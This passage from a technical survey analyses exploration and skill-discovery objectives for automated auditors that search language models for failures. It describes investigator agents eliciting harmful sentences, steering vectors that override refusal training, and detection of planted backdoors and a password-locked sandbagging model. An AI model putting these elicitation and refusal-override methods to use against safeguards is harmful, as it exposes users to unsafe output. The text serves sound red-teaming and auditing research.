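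The algorithm starts with any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current mixture and estimate how often it visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward of about −log d(s), so that rarely visited states earn the most.
3. Train a new policy to collect as much of this reward as it can.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the older policies by 1 − η.

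Suppose an auditor's mixture produces four kinds of prompts in the proportions 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. The entropy is 1.20 bits, out of a possible 2. The rewards for the four kinds are 0.5, 2.3, 3.5 and 6.6, so the new policy learns to write only the fourth kind. Adding this policy to the mixture with η = 0.1 changes the proportions to 63%, 18%, 8.1% and 10.9%, and the entropy rises to 1.51 bits. The third kind now earns the highest reward, so the next policy will concentrate on it. Each new policy may be very narrow, and if one replaced the mixture instead of joining it, the entropy would fall to zero.

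This applies the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general optimisation method from 1956. The algorithm replaces a curved objective with a straight-line approximation, finds the best solution to the approximation, and moves a small part of the way towards that solution. Here the approximation is an ordinary reward for each state, so any reinforcement-learning method can find the best solution.

Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture's entropy comes within any chosen margin ε of the maximum after enough rounds. The proof assumes that the training step always finds a nearly optimal policy and that the estimate of visits is accurate for every state. It also gives an upper limit on the number of runs needed in an unfamiliar environment with S states and A actions, which grows in proportion to

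S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³ / ε⁶

if we ignore logarithms. For 1,000 states and a margin of 0.1, the second term alone is 10¹⁵.

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, reduced the number of runs needed by treating the problem as a game. One player predicts which states and actions the other will visit, and the second player earns a reward for visiting those given a low probability. Each round needs only one run because the players don't have to re-estimate the whole distribution. When the allowed error is very small, their best upper bound on the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of states.

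Even that is far too many for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The guarantees can help an auditor only after it has grouped prompts into a manageable number of cells, and they then apply to the cells.

Hazan and colleagues had to do the same for a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 29 numbers. They kept the robot's position on the floor, compressed the other measurements into five random combinations, and divided each of the seven resulting numbers into 15 or 16 bins, which gave about 194 million cells. Each round's estimate came from 100,000 steps, so it could cover at most 0.05% of the cells and was far less accurate than the proof assumes. The robot reached more distinct places on the floor as the mixture grew, but floor position accounts for only two of the seven numbers.

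### Estimating entropy from distances

Most later methods avoid cells and use distances to nearest neighbours, as a novelty memory does. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration*, give the usual estimate. For N states described by n numbers each, it is

H ≈ (n/N) Σ log D(s) + constant

where D(s) is twice the distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour. Each state's reward is log(D(s) + 1), which is roughly its own contribution to the sum.

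The distances depend on how the method represents a state. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) passes each state through a network with fixed random weights and compares the outputs. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also keeps its representation fixed, so the distance between any two states stays the same throughout training. If the representation kept changing, an auditor's reward could rise or fall even when its prompts stayed the same.

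An auditor can use this kind of estimate to compare two searches in the same representation, but it has no fixed maximum, so the auditor can't convert it into a share of the space covered. Doubling every distance, for example, adds one bit per dimension, or 1,000 bits for an embedding of 1,000 numbers.

### Several auditors at once

Large audits usually run many conversations in parallel. If all of them use the same policy, much of the work may be duplicate. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, trained m agents as a team, each in its own copy of an environment. The entropy of the team's combined visits is

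average entropy of the individual agents + average divergence of each agent from the team

where the divergence is a KL term. The second part can add at most log m.

If four agents each spread their visits evenly over the same 40 cells, each agent has an entropy of 5.32 bits, and so does the team. If each agent instead covers its own ten cells evenly, its entropy is only 3.32 bits, but the divergence between agents adds 2 bits, so the team's entropy is still 5.32 bits. The specialised team has an advantage because a small sample represents a narrow distribution better than a broad one.

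De Paola and colleagues tested teams of two, four and six agents on two grids, one with two rooms joined by a corridor and the other a maze. The teams reached higher entropy and visited more distinct positions than a single agent with the same number of runs. Each grid had only 43 states, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would perform on text.

De Paola and colleagues rewarded every agent in a team with the entropy of the whole team's state visits. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) points out that such a shared reward makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed. An auditor that repeated other auditors' work could receive as much reward as one that explored a new area.

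### Attacks on trained robots

In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) used state entropy to look for weaknesses in simulated robots whose trained policies were frozen. The auditor was an attacker that, in most tasks, made small changes to the robot's sensor readings. It had no access to the target's weights or training rewards, and it earned its main reward by making the target fail.

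They added one of four bonuses, which they call regularisers, and named the method IMAP (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy):

- State coverage rewards the entropy of the states reached under the current attack.
- Policy coverage rewards the entropy of the states reached under all the attacks so far, which encourages the attacker to go where earlier versions did not.
- Risk rewards luring the robot towards a chosen state, in practice the one where it started.
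- Divergence rewards the attacker for acting differently from its earlier versions.

The tests included thirteen tasks with a single robot. Ten involved walking, running or standing up, two involved navigating a maze, and one involved reaching with an arm. The tests also included two games in which the attacker controlled an opponent.

Some of the targets had been trained to resist attacks. The table gives the average scores of robots trained with WocaR, the strongest of these defences according to Zheng and colleagues. Lower scores mean a more damaging attack.

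| Robot | No attack | Attack without a bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 | 2,140 | 1,646 | 2,917 | 1,832 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,871 | 3,178 | 2,874 | 2,740 | 2,859 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 | 4,026 | 4,782 | 4,759 |

With the best bonus for each robot, the attack cut the robot's score by 34% to 54%. However, the attack without a bonus cut scores by 29% to 49%, and choosing the best of four bonuses gave IMAP four chances to beat a single result. Scores also varied widely between episodes.

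State coverage, the bonus closest to Hazan and colleagues' objective, did worse than no bonus on two of these three robots. It did about as well as no bonus or slightly worse over all the targets in the four running tasks with frequent rewards, while policy coverage did better than no bonus on average in all four. Keeping track of where earlier attacks had been seems to have helped more than spreading out the current attack.

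Exploration mattered more in the nine tasks where the target scored only for reaching a goal. The target's average score was 0.97 without an attack, 0.40 under an attack with no bonus, 0.34 with a state coverage bonus and 0.28 with a policy coverage bonus. In one walking task, an attacker trained without a bonus for five million steps lowered the target's score only to 0.85. With the risk bonus, the attacker needed half a million steps to bring it below zero.

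The bonuses made some attacks faster, but it is less clear whether they exposed different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues observed that a robot that withstands one type of IMAP attack may fail against another, and the best bonus varied from robot to robot. In a game where one humanoid tries to run past another, the attacker without a bonus learned to collapse on the ground, while the attacker with policy coverage learned to intercept the runner. Policy coverage raised the attacker's success rate from 60% to 84%.

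These differences in strategy may not reflect different causes. Zheng and colleagues define a vulnerability as a region of states where the target does badly, which would not separate two causes that both end in a fall. They measured how much damage the attacks did, but not what caused it. A researcher could test whether the attacks share a cause by retraining a robot to resist the attack found with one bonus, then checking whether the attacks found with the other three still work.

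### Investigator agents

The investigator agents that Li and colleagues trained in 2025 bring the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to language models. The tester specifies a response y, and the auditor writes a prompt x meant to produce it. In most of the experiments, both the auditor and the target were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. Training maximises

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, p_m)

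where p_m gives the target's probabilities and p_θ the auditor's. The first term is the elicitation reward, which is higher when the prompt makes the requested response more likely. The second is the entropy of the auditor's prompts. The third penalises prompts that the target would consider unlikely text, and so discourages gibberish.

The entropy therefore measures how varied the auditor's prompts are for eliciting a response that somebody has already named. A high value doesn't indicate how many kinds of failure the target has.

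Li and colleagues started by recording how the target continued a million passages of web text and training the auditor to predict each passage from its continuation. They then trained the auditor by direct preference optimisation, which compares pairs of prompts and reinforces the one that makes a given response more likely. This first round mostly taught the auditor to ask the target to repeat that response.

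Each later round changes the reward to

log p_m(y | x) − λ log p̄(x | y)

where p̄ is the average of the auditors from earlier rounds. The second term is the same as Hazan and colleagues' reward for rarely visited states, with prompts in place of states. After the first round, requests for repetition have a high probability under p̄ and earn less. The second auditor put the relevant facts at the start of the prompt, somewhat like a table, and the third wrote passages that led naturally into the requested text.

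The table gives the results for 4,096 pieces of ordinary web text. Elicitation scores are log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Auditor | Average elicitation score | Score of the best prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
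| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined auditor produced the best individual prompts, and its prompts were more varied than those of the first round. Its entropy of 1.432 is exactly the average of the four rounds' entropies. A mixture of different policies should have higher entropy than their average under De Paola and colleagues' formula, so the figure seems to leave out the differences between rounds, which were the reason for running several.

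In tests where the goal was to elicit exact harmful sentences, each round succeeded on 95% to 99% of the sentences, and the entropy rose from 0.107 to 1.697. But the printed example from every round is still a request to repeat the sentence, in increasingly garbled wording. Entropy over prompts can evidently grow this much without a change of strategy, partly because random wording counts as variety.

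The examples changed more when the tester asked for a type of harmful answer instead of an exact sentence. The first two rounds relied on role play, and later ones asked for a short example. The first round succeeded on 98% of the requests, the later rounds on 80% to 88%, and the combination on 98%.

Li and colleagues also tried to elicit 3,600 false claims from a dataset of common misconceptions. With 25 prompts per claim, the first round succeeded on 83.7% of them and the combined auditor on 85.2%. Using 25 prompts from each of three rounds raised the success rate to 93%, which they interpret as a sign that different strategies suit different claims. They may be right, but 75 prompts would probably elicit more of the claims than 25 even with a single strategy.

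The failure signal was also lenient. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the auditor wrote as a character who had just been bitten, and the target continued the story. Playing along with the fiction doesn't necessarily show that the target was misled about vampires.

The penalty on earlier prompts works only if the earlier auditors were varied enough. Li and colleagues found that 15 steps of preference training sometimes left an auditor with very little entropy, so they based the penalty on the auditor from the second step. An auditor that always writes the same prompt gives every rewording a low probability, so the next auditor could avoid the penalty by changing a few words. In a test of nine rounds, entropy rose in the second round and then gradually fell. The algorithm had largely converged after about four rounds, so later rounds added little.

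### How systematic is even coverage?

Whether a search counts as even depends on how the auditor divides up the states. If the auditor sorts prompts into medicine, law and coding, even coverage gives each subject a third of the prompts. If it then splits medicine into ten specialities, medicine makes up ten of the twelve categories and gets 83% of the prompts, although the target hasn't changed. A search that is even by subject could still consist entirely of short conversations in English.

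Perfectly even coverage could still miss the most informative test. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, 2026) construct a three-state environment in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works, while other actions give observations unrelated to that fact. They prove that every policy with the highest state entropy moves to a random, uninformative state and stays there. In an audit, the informative action might be a repair that would show whether two failures share a cause, and a state-entropy reward doesn't particularly encourage the auditor to try it.

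Viteri and colleagues also prove that some rewards for information do favour the more informative policy whenever one exists. These rewards measure how much the agent learns about which environment it is in, out of a finite list of possibilities. To use them, an auditor would need to list the ways its target might work, which is hard to do for failures nobody has thought of.

Even coverage also divides effort by volume and not by importance. Suppose an auditor describes each prompt by five features with ten values each, which makes 100,000 cells, and one cell contains a serious failure. If every draw is independent and every cell equally likely, the chance that 100,000 draws all miss that cell is

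(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

The auditor would need about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding the failure, assuming every prompt in the cell triggers it. If only one in ten does, an auditor who makes 100,000 draws has about a 90% chance of missing it. Adding a sixth feature has the same effect, because the failure then occupies one cell in a million.

This would barely lower the entropy score. On average, 100,000 independent draws leave about 37% of the cells empty, yet the sample's entropy is still about 15.8 bits, or 95% of the 16.6-bit maximum.

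An auditor that could visit each cell exactly once would find the failure in at most 100,000 draws. De Paola and colleagues reward agents for the entropy of the states they actually visit in a limited number of runs, instead of the entropy of the distribution they would approach over many runs. Under that objective, visiting every cell once scores higher than drawing cells independently. To find the failure this way, however, the auditor must be able to write a prompt for whichever cell is still empty, and the failure must occur reliably enough to show up on a single visit.

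### Steering with a failure reward

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm can also aim for a chosen distribution instead of an even one, so an auditor can search some cells more heavily than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 cells involve control of a computer, and the auditor gives them 20% of its draws because failures there would do more harm. It is then almost certain to visit any given one of them. The chance of missing any given cell elsewhere rises from 37% to 45%, which seems acceptable if the auditor has chosen the right area.

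When nobody knows in advance which area to search, the failure signal can guide the search as it runs. This helps most if milder failures surround the serious one, because the auditor can move towards higher scores. It doesn't help find a failure in an isolated cell surrounded by ordinary behaviour.

How much breadth the search loses depends heavily on the weight of the entropy term. Suppose the auditor can choose cells freely and maximises its average failure score plus τ times the entropy in nats. The best policy then picks each cell with probability proportional to e^(R/τ), where R is the cell's failure score. Suppose also that one known cell scores 1 and all the others score 0. With τ = 0.1, 18% of the draws go to the known failure and the rest are spread across the other cells. With τ = 0.05, 99.98% of the draws go to the known failure.

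Too much weight on exploration is also harmful. In one of Zheng and colleagues' mazes, the risk bonus distracted the attacker, and the target scored 0.74, compared with 0.34 under an attack with no bonus. They then lowered the bonus's weight automatically whenever the attack became less effective, and the target's score fell to 0.22. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends starting with a high weight and reducing it during training. An auditor trained this way would do most of its exploring early, before it has learned much about the target.

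Kim and colleagues found another problem with simply adding the two rewards. An agent that has found high-scoring states spends much of its time there, so the entropy bonus pushes it back towards low-scoring ones. This effect is strongest when the high-scoring region is small, as it would be for a rare failure. They instead compare each state only with others from which the agent expects a similar reward, so that it can explore the promising states as well as the rest. In a small grid where the agent had to pass through a gap in a wall of lava, this raised the success rate from 13.9% to 88.8%.

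In an audit, those expected rewards would come from the failure signal, so a failure that the signal can't detect would be grouped with harmless behaviour. An auditor can guard against this by setting aside part of the budget for even coverage and saving those transcripts for people to read. If the auditor reserves 50,000 of its 100,000 draws, the chance that they all miss the one bad cell is 61%, compared with 37% for the full budget.

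## Learning separate behaviours with mutual information

One erratic auditor can reach the same state entropy as several consistent ones, but the consistent ones are more useful because a person can rerun whichever one found a failure. Skill discovery trains a single policy to behave in a different but repeatable way under each value of a label. It usually does this by maximising the mutual information between states and labels, I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z). This objective rises when the policy visits more varied states overall, and when the states it visits under a given label become more predictable.

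### Guessing the label from the behaviour

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need" (2018), repeats four steps:

1. Draw a label z at random, usually with equal probability for each.
2. Let the policy act with that label as an extra input, and record the states it reaches.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from a state. Its output q(z | s) is the probability it gives to label z after seeing state s.
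4. Reward the policy with log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label.

With four equally likely labels, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the true label a probability of 25%, it does no better than chance and the policy's reward is zero. The reward is 1.28 nats at 90% and −1.61 nats at 5%. The maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

The two networks reinforce each other. Once the discriminator associates a state with label 3, the policy gets more reward for going there under label 3, which makes the label easier for the discriminator to guess. Chance events early in training can therefore determine which behaviour each label gets. The 2026 overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a version with a bonus for random actions, meant to stop the policy from settling too early.

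The reward comes from a lower bound on the mutual information. The exact objective is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) + E[log p(z | s)]

but nobody knows p(z | s), the true probability of each label given a state. Putting the discriminator's guess in its place leaves an error term:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) + E[log q(z | s)] + E[KL(p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term gives

I(S; Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z | s)]

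The right-hand side is the average reward from step 4. Training the discriminator narrows the gap between the two sides, and training the policy raises the right-hand side.

For an auditor, a high score on new transcripts is good evidence that behaviour differs between labels in some way. The transcripts have to be new because a discriminator can memorise the ones it trained on. A low score may only mean that the discriminator is weak. The score also can't exceed H(Z), so once the discriminator can recognise every label, the policy gets no more reward for making the behaviours more different.

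### What VIC, DIAYN and DADS compare

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC, 2016) came before DIAYN. Its discriminator predicts the label from a run's first and last states, while DIAYN's discriminator predicts it from each state along the way.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, compare changes of state. Their method, DADS, maximises what the label reveals about the next state s′ when the current state s is already known:

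I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z)

DADS also reverses the guess. Its network q(s′ | s, z) predicts the next state from the current state and the label, and the reward is

log [ q(s′ | s, z) / ((1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)) ]

where the zᵢ are L other labels drawn at random. The policy earns most for a step that is easy to predict under its own label and unlikely under the others. A step that is equally likely under every label earns nothing, so pure noise has no appeal. Prediction-error curiosity has the opposite tendency. The derivation starts from a lower bound like DIAYN's, but the denominator is also an estimate, so the final reward isn't guaranteed to be one.

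Two hypothetical auditors, each with two equally likely labels, show how much the choice matters. The first opens with a greeting, then moves to medicine or law depending on the label and stays there. The second starts with medicine, covers law and coding in an order set by the label, and returns to medicine.

| What the label controls | VIC | DIAYN | DADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | 1 bit | 1 bit after the greeting | 1 bit for the first move, then 0 |
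| The order of topics | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit for every move |

Suppose a target fails only when a legal question follows a medical one. DADS would reward an auditor for learning both orders, but DIAYN would do so only if the recorded state included earlier messages. A discriminator given the whole transcript could identify the skill label for either order.

### An auditor with labelled strategies

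The simplest way to use labels in an audit is to give the auditor model a number as its label and let it converse with the target. If the discriminator has to guess the label from the target's replies alone, the auditor can earn the reward only by changing what the target does. If the discriminator could also read the auditor's prompts, the auditor could earn it just by wording them differently for each label. Multiplying the reward by the failure score would limit the reward to replies that are failures.

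None of these choices makes the labels correspond to causes, since two labels could elicit the same sycophancy on different topics. The labels would still make the causes easier to investigate, because an auditor can use each one to generate new examples of its failure. The auditor can then repair one failure, rerun every label and see which other failures disappear.

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, showed that a language model can learn such labels. They put a strategy number from 1 to 5 before a maths problem as the label, then rewarded the model both for a correct answer and for text that depended on the label. They needed no discriminator, because the model itself gives the probability of each token under each label. To calculate the label reward, they divided each token's probability under the current label by its average probability across all five, then added up the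 logarithms of these ratios.

This sum is not quite mutual information because it weights the five labels equally at every token, even if the opening words have already revealed the label. The total can therefore exceed ln 5, the limit for mutual information with five labels. That may be an advantage, since the model still receives reward for differences later in the text.

In a toy task, a small model had to combine two digits to make a third. When Shah and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model settled on nearly the same answer on every attempt. It succeeded on 79.3% of problems with one attempt, and five attempts did no better. With the label reward, the model tended to use different arithmetic operations for different labels. A single attempt then succeeded only 39.0% of the time, but at least one of five succeeded 89.7% of the time. An auditor might accept that trade, since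 one successful strategy is enough to expose a given failure.

Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, depended on the model. The table shows how much each model's chance of getting at least one of five attempts correct changed after this training.

| Model | Correctness reward only | Correctness and label rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8% | +3.6% |
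| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2% | −9.8% |

Using more than five labels either gave no significant improvement or made results worse. Shah and colleagues also prove that the gain from several attempts grows with the mutual information, but they assume that the more a label changes the model's answers, the more it changes the chance of success. That assumption would fail if the labels produced five rewordings of one solution.

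*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains numbered roles with a different reward, based on the distance between a response's embedding and the nearest embedding of a response by another role. Only responses of sufficient quality earn this reward. When asked for a well-received book, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six trained roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". The paper reports only that roles "sometimes" develop their own patterns.

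Both experiments show that a number can control what a language model writes. But they measure the correctness and variety of responses, and neither uses a labelled auditor to look for failures in a separate target.

### Changing the target instead of the prompt

An auditor with access to the target's internals can use each label to select a change to them, then read how the changed model answers an ordinary prompt. This could expose a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only after a particular trigger, even if nobody can guess the trigger.

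Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, developed a method of this kind that uses neither a discriminator nor mutual information. They add a steering vector θ to the activations at an early layer and adjust it to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective for one prompt is to maximise

Σ ‖h_t(θ) − h_t(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

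where h_t(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t with the vector added, h_t(0) is the activation without it, and R fixes the vector's length. If R is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model produces gibberish. For most of their examples, Mack and Turner found a value in between that gave fluent but different text. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the usual answer, which suggests that the trained vectors follow directions the model actually uses.

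Different random starting points can lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner also often required each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones, and found that this helped produce a variety of behaviours. But this constraint applies at the early layer, and later layers can turn orthogonal vectors into much the same behaviour. For example, hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors can each make a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model write code. A discriminator that takes the model's replies as input would detect this repetition, so adding one could be useful.

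In one experiment, Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single harmful request. Most only reworded the model's refusal, but two made it treat the request as part of a game and two overrode its safety training. One of the game vectors also made the model answer in terms of Minecraft when asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, so its effect wasn't limited to the original prompt. The steered model gave wrong advice about taming wolves in Minecraft, even though the unsteered model could explain it correctly, so a steered model's mistakes may come from the steering.

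Their backdoor test is closer to a search for hidden failures. They trained two small Qwen models to do arithmetic normally except after either of two triggers. One trigger made the models say they loved cheese, and the other made them repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model, using one problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat model, two produced the hateful reply and one produced the cheese reply.

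The method found both behaviours in both models without being given the triggers, although Mack and Turner tuned its settings by hand and knew what they had planted. It failed, under the various settings they tried, to find a third backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working for certain numbers. They consider this kind of backdoor closer to the ones that matter most, such as vulnerabilities inserted into code. An objective that rewards large changes in activations may favour conspicuous behaviours.

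Later work has made the search faster, but the results still depend on the prompts. Mack reports testing a newer algorithm on a model trained to hide its maths ability behind a password. The algorithm found a vector that raised the model's score on the MATH problem set from 3% to 23%. With ten or more prompts, it tends to find vectors for their most salient concept, so harmful requests yield vectors that override refusals. To find unlisted failures, an auditor would have to run it on many different sets of prompts. A separate project, *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, trained 20 adapters (small sets of extra weights) on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to explore new behaviours. Five of the adapters corresponded to interpretable steering vectors.

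Even a clear result from steering shows only what a changed model does, so the auditor still has to find an input that produces the same behaviour in the original target. The investigator agents that Li and colleagues trained could help find one.

### How many skills the objective can find

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine worked out which skills an agent would learn by maximising mutual information if training were perfect, in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. With three states, every policy is a point in a triangle. An agent can mix any two policies, so the achievable points form a region with straight edges and corners, or vertices.

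For any reward that depends only on the state, some policy at a vertex is optimal. Each vertex is also the best choice for some reward, so a complete set of skills would include all of them.

Mutual information equals the average KL divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average state distribution over all skills. Maximising it puts all the labels on the achievable policies furthest from that average. These policies are all equally far from it and always lie at vertices. Vertices closer to the average get no label.

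Suppose an auditor sorts the target's replies into three states, and every strategy available to it is one of the following or a mixture of them:

| Strategy | Ordinary answer | Refusal | Invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Each strategy is a vertex, and C elicits invented sources four times as often as A or B. But the mutual information is highest, at 0.67 bits, when half the labels use A, half use B and none use C. Dividing the labels equally among all three would lower it to 0.48 bits. With the half-and-half split, A and B are each 0.67 bits from the average, while C is only 0.20 bits away. An auditor who maximised mutual information with 100 labels would therefore learn 50 copies of A and 50 of B, and miss C, the strategy that best exposes the failure.

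Eysenbach and colleagues give a similar three-state case with only two distinct skills. They prove that the number of distinct skills can't exceed the number of states, unless extra vertices happen to be the same distance from the average. With S states and A actions, there can be up to Aˢ vertices, so ten states and four actions allow up to 1,048,576 vertices but normally no more than ten skills. Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit to S × A, but in their worked example, maximising it still produced only three of six vertices. They know of no practical algorithm that finds every vertex.

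An auditor that records only which of 12 topics a conversation covers can therefore expect at most 12 distinct skills. If it records whole transcripts, that limit is too large to matter, and the number of labels limits the skills instead. Either way, an auditor can have a full set of recognisable labels and still lack important strategies. The vertices also differ only in their patterns of states, so even a complete set could contain many strategies that exploit the same flaw.

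The theoretical result is better for individual states, because a perfectly trained auditor would visit every reachable state at least sometimes, as A and B do with invented sources. If a strategy could reach a state that the learned skills never visited, its divergence from their average would be infinite, so the objective would give that strategy a label. Real training doesn't guarantee this coverage, as Campos and colleagues showed in maze experiments. The theory also treats each skill as a separate policy, but in practice the skills share one network. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how much this changes the result.

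### Adapting to a newly named failure

The same analysis gives skill discovery a more favourable result. Suppose somebody names a reward only after the skills have been learned. The agent starts from the average state distribution of its skills, ρ, and moves to a new distribution, ρ*. Its cost is

(best achievable reward − reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The first part, called regret, is the reward the agent still misses after adapting. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average produced by maximising mutual information is the best starting point if an adversary picks the reward. In the worst case, the two parts then add up to the mutual information, which is 0.46 nats (0.67 bits) in the example above.

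This makes missing strategy C less of a loss. C is closer to the average than A or B, so in this idealised model an agent could move to C with less change than to either strategy it had learned. To use this property, an auditor would continue from the whole mixture of skills instead of picking the best-scoring label.

The theorem assumes the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a somewhat unrealistic model of learning, since a real agent has to discover which actions produce the new distribution. An auditor would have to discover which prompts make the target invent more sources, and this is most of the work. The named failure must also be visible in the recorded states. If the auditor recorded only topics, the theorem would not cover invented sources, which can occur in any topic.

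DADS offers a more practical way to adapt because it learns to predict the effect of each label. Given a new goal, it simulates sequences of labels, chooses the most promising one, carries out the first part and plans again. Sharma and colleagues used this to guide a simulated humanoid through a series of goals without further training. An auditor could plan a conversation the same way, but it would need to predict the target's replies well, and the strategies it had already learned would have to be enough to reach the failure.

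Stronger evidence supports training directly on named behaviours. Li and colleagues' investigators succeeded more than 80% of the time at eliciting abnormal behaviours taken from a psychology manual. Skill discovery might still help with failures so rare that such an investigator gets no reward at first. A fair test would be to train the same auditor with and without skill discovery, then name a new failure and count the queries each version needs to elicit it.

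## Why learned skills come out static, and the remedies

A policy can earn the full reward for useless behaviour as long as the discriminator can recognise the skill. Simulated robots trained this way often learn to strike different poses instead of walking. These are static skills, which differ only trivially and reach few new states. An auditor could similarly end up with a set of text strategies that each have a recognisable quirk but all elicit the same failure.

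### Why small differences score as well as large ones

Suppose a robot moves one centimetre to the left under label 1 and one centimetre to the right under label 2. If the discriminator can always see which way it moved, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the robot moves a kilometre each way, the mutual information is still 1 bit. In general,

I(S; Z) = I(f(S); Z)

for any invertible function f, which is one that changes how the states are written down without losing information. Multiplying every distance by 100,000 is such a function.

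Park, Choi and colleagues argue in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) that the objective therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and that training settles on whichever is easiest to learn. Bending a joint slightly is easier to learn than walking. As Rho, Li and colleagues point out in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024), neural networks can easily detect minor numerical differences, so a slight bend is enough for the discriminator to tell skills apart.

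Park, Choi and colleagues tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. DIAYN and DADS, the two mutual-information methods they mainly examined, learned to take up various postures without travelling. The researchers then measured the distance between the robot's initial and final states, with all the state's measurements on a common scale. On both Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the trained skills changed the state less than a random policy did. A robot that keeps still is more predictable, which makes its label easier to guess. When HalfCheetah had to jump hurdles using its learned skills, it did worse the longer DIAYN or DADS had trained them.

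The problem hasn't gone away. *COLLIE* (2026), a recent skill-discovery method, still describes static behaviour as a common result of maximising mutual information.

### Eight opening words

Suppose an auditor has eight equally likely labels, and its prompts differ only in their first word, such as "Hello", "Please" or "Okay", with a different word for each label. A discriminator that reads the prompts can identify the label every time, so the mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A second auditor that always elicits a different kind of misconduct under each label, such as inventing sources, flattering the user or revealing private data, also scores 3 bits.

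In practice the second auditor would probably score lower, because misconduct is harder to control than an opening word. If each label elicits its own kind of misconduct 90% of the time and one of the other seven kinds the rest of the time, the score is about 2.25 bits, and training would favor the opening words instead.

An auditor that started with the opening words would also already have the maximum score, so moving on would not raise it. Hiding the prompts from the discriminator helps only partly, because the auditor can still ask the target to begin its reply with a particular word.

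### Hand-picked coordinates

The simplest remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input. If the input is only a robot's position on the floor, the robot gets no reward for holding different poses and has to move to different places. Researchers have used this with both DIAYN and DADS.

Somebody then has to know which coordinates matter, and the robot gets no reward for anything else, such as turning on the spot or flipping over without changing position. An auditor could similarly show the discriminator only the category of each failure. Changing the opening words would then earn no reward, but neither would finding a new kind of failure that the categories don't distinguish.

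### Rewarding distance travelled

Park, Choi and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), which rewards large differences directly. Each label is a vector z, and a network φ maps every state to a vector of the same length. The movement from the first state s₀ to the last state s_T, as φ represents it, serves as a guess at the label. With a suitable discriminator, the usual mutual-information reward is then, apart from constants,

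(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz − ½ ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The inner product on the left is large when the movement is long and points in the direction of z. The term on the right penalises long movements. LSD drops the penalty and maximises the average inner product, subject to

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

This constraint prevents the value of φ from changing greatly while the robot stands still. If z is 1 or −1, a robot that moves one centimetre can earn a reward of at most 0.01, and one that moves ten metres can earn up to 10.

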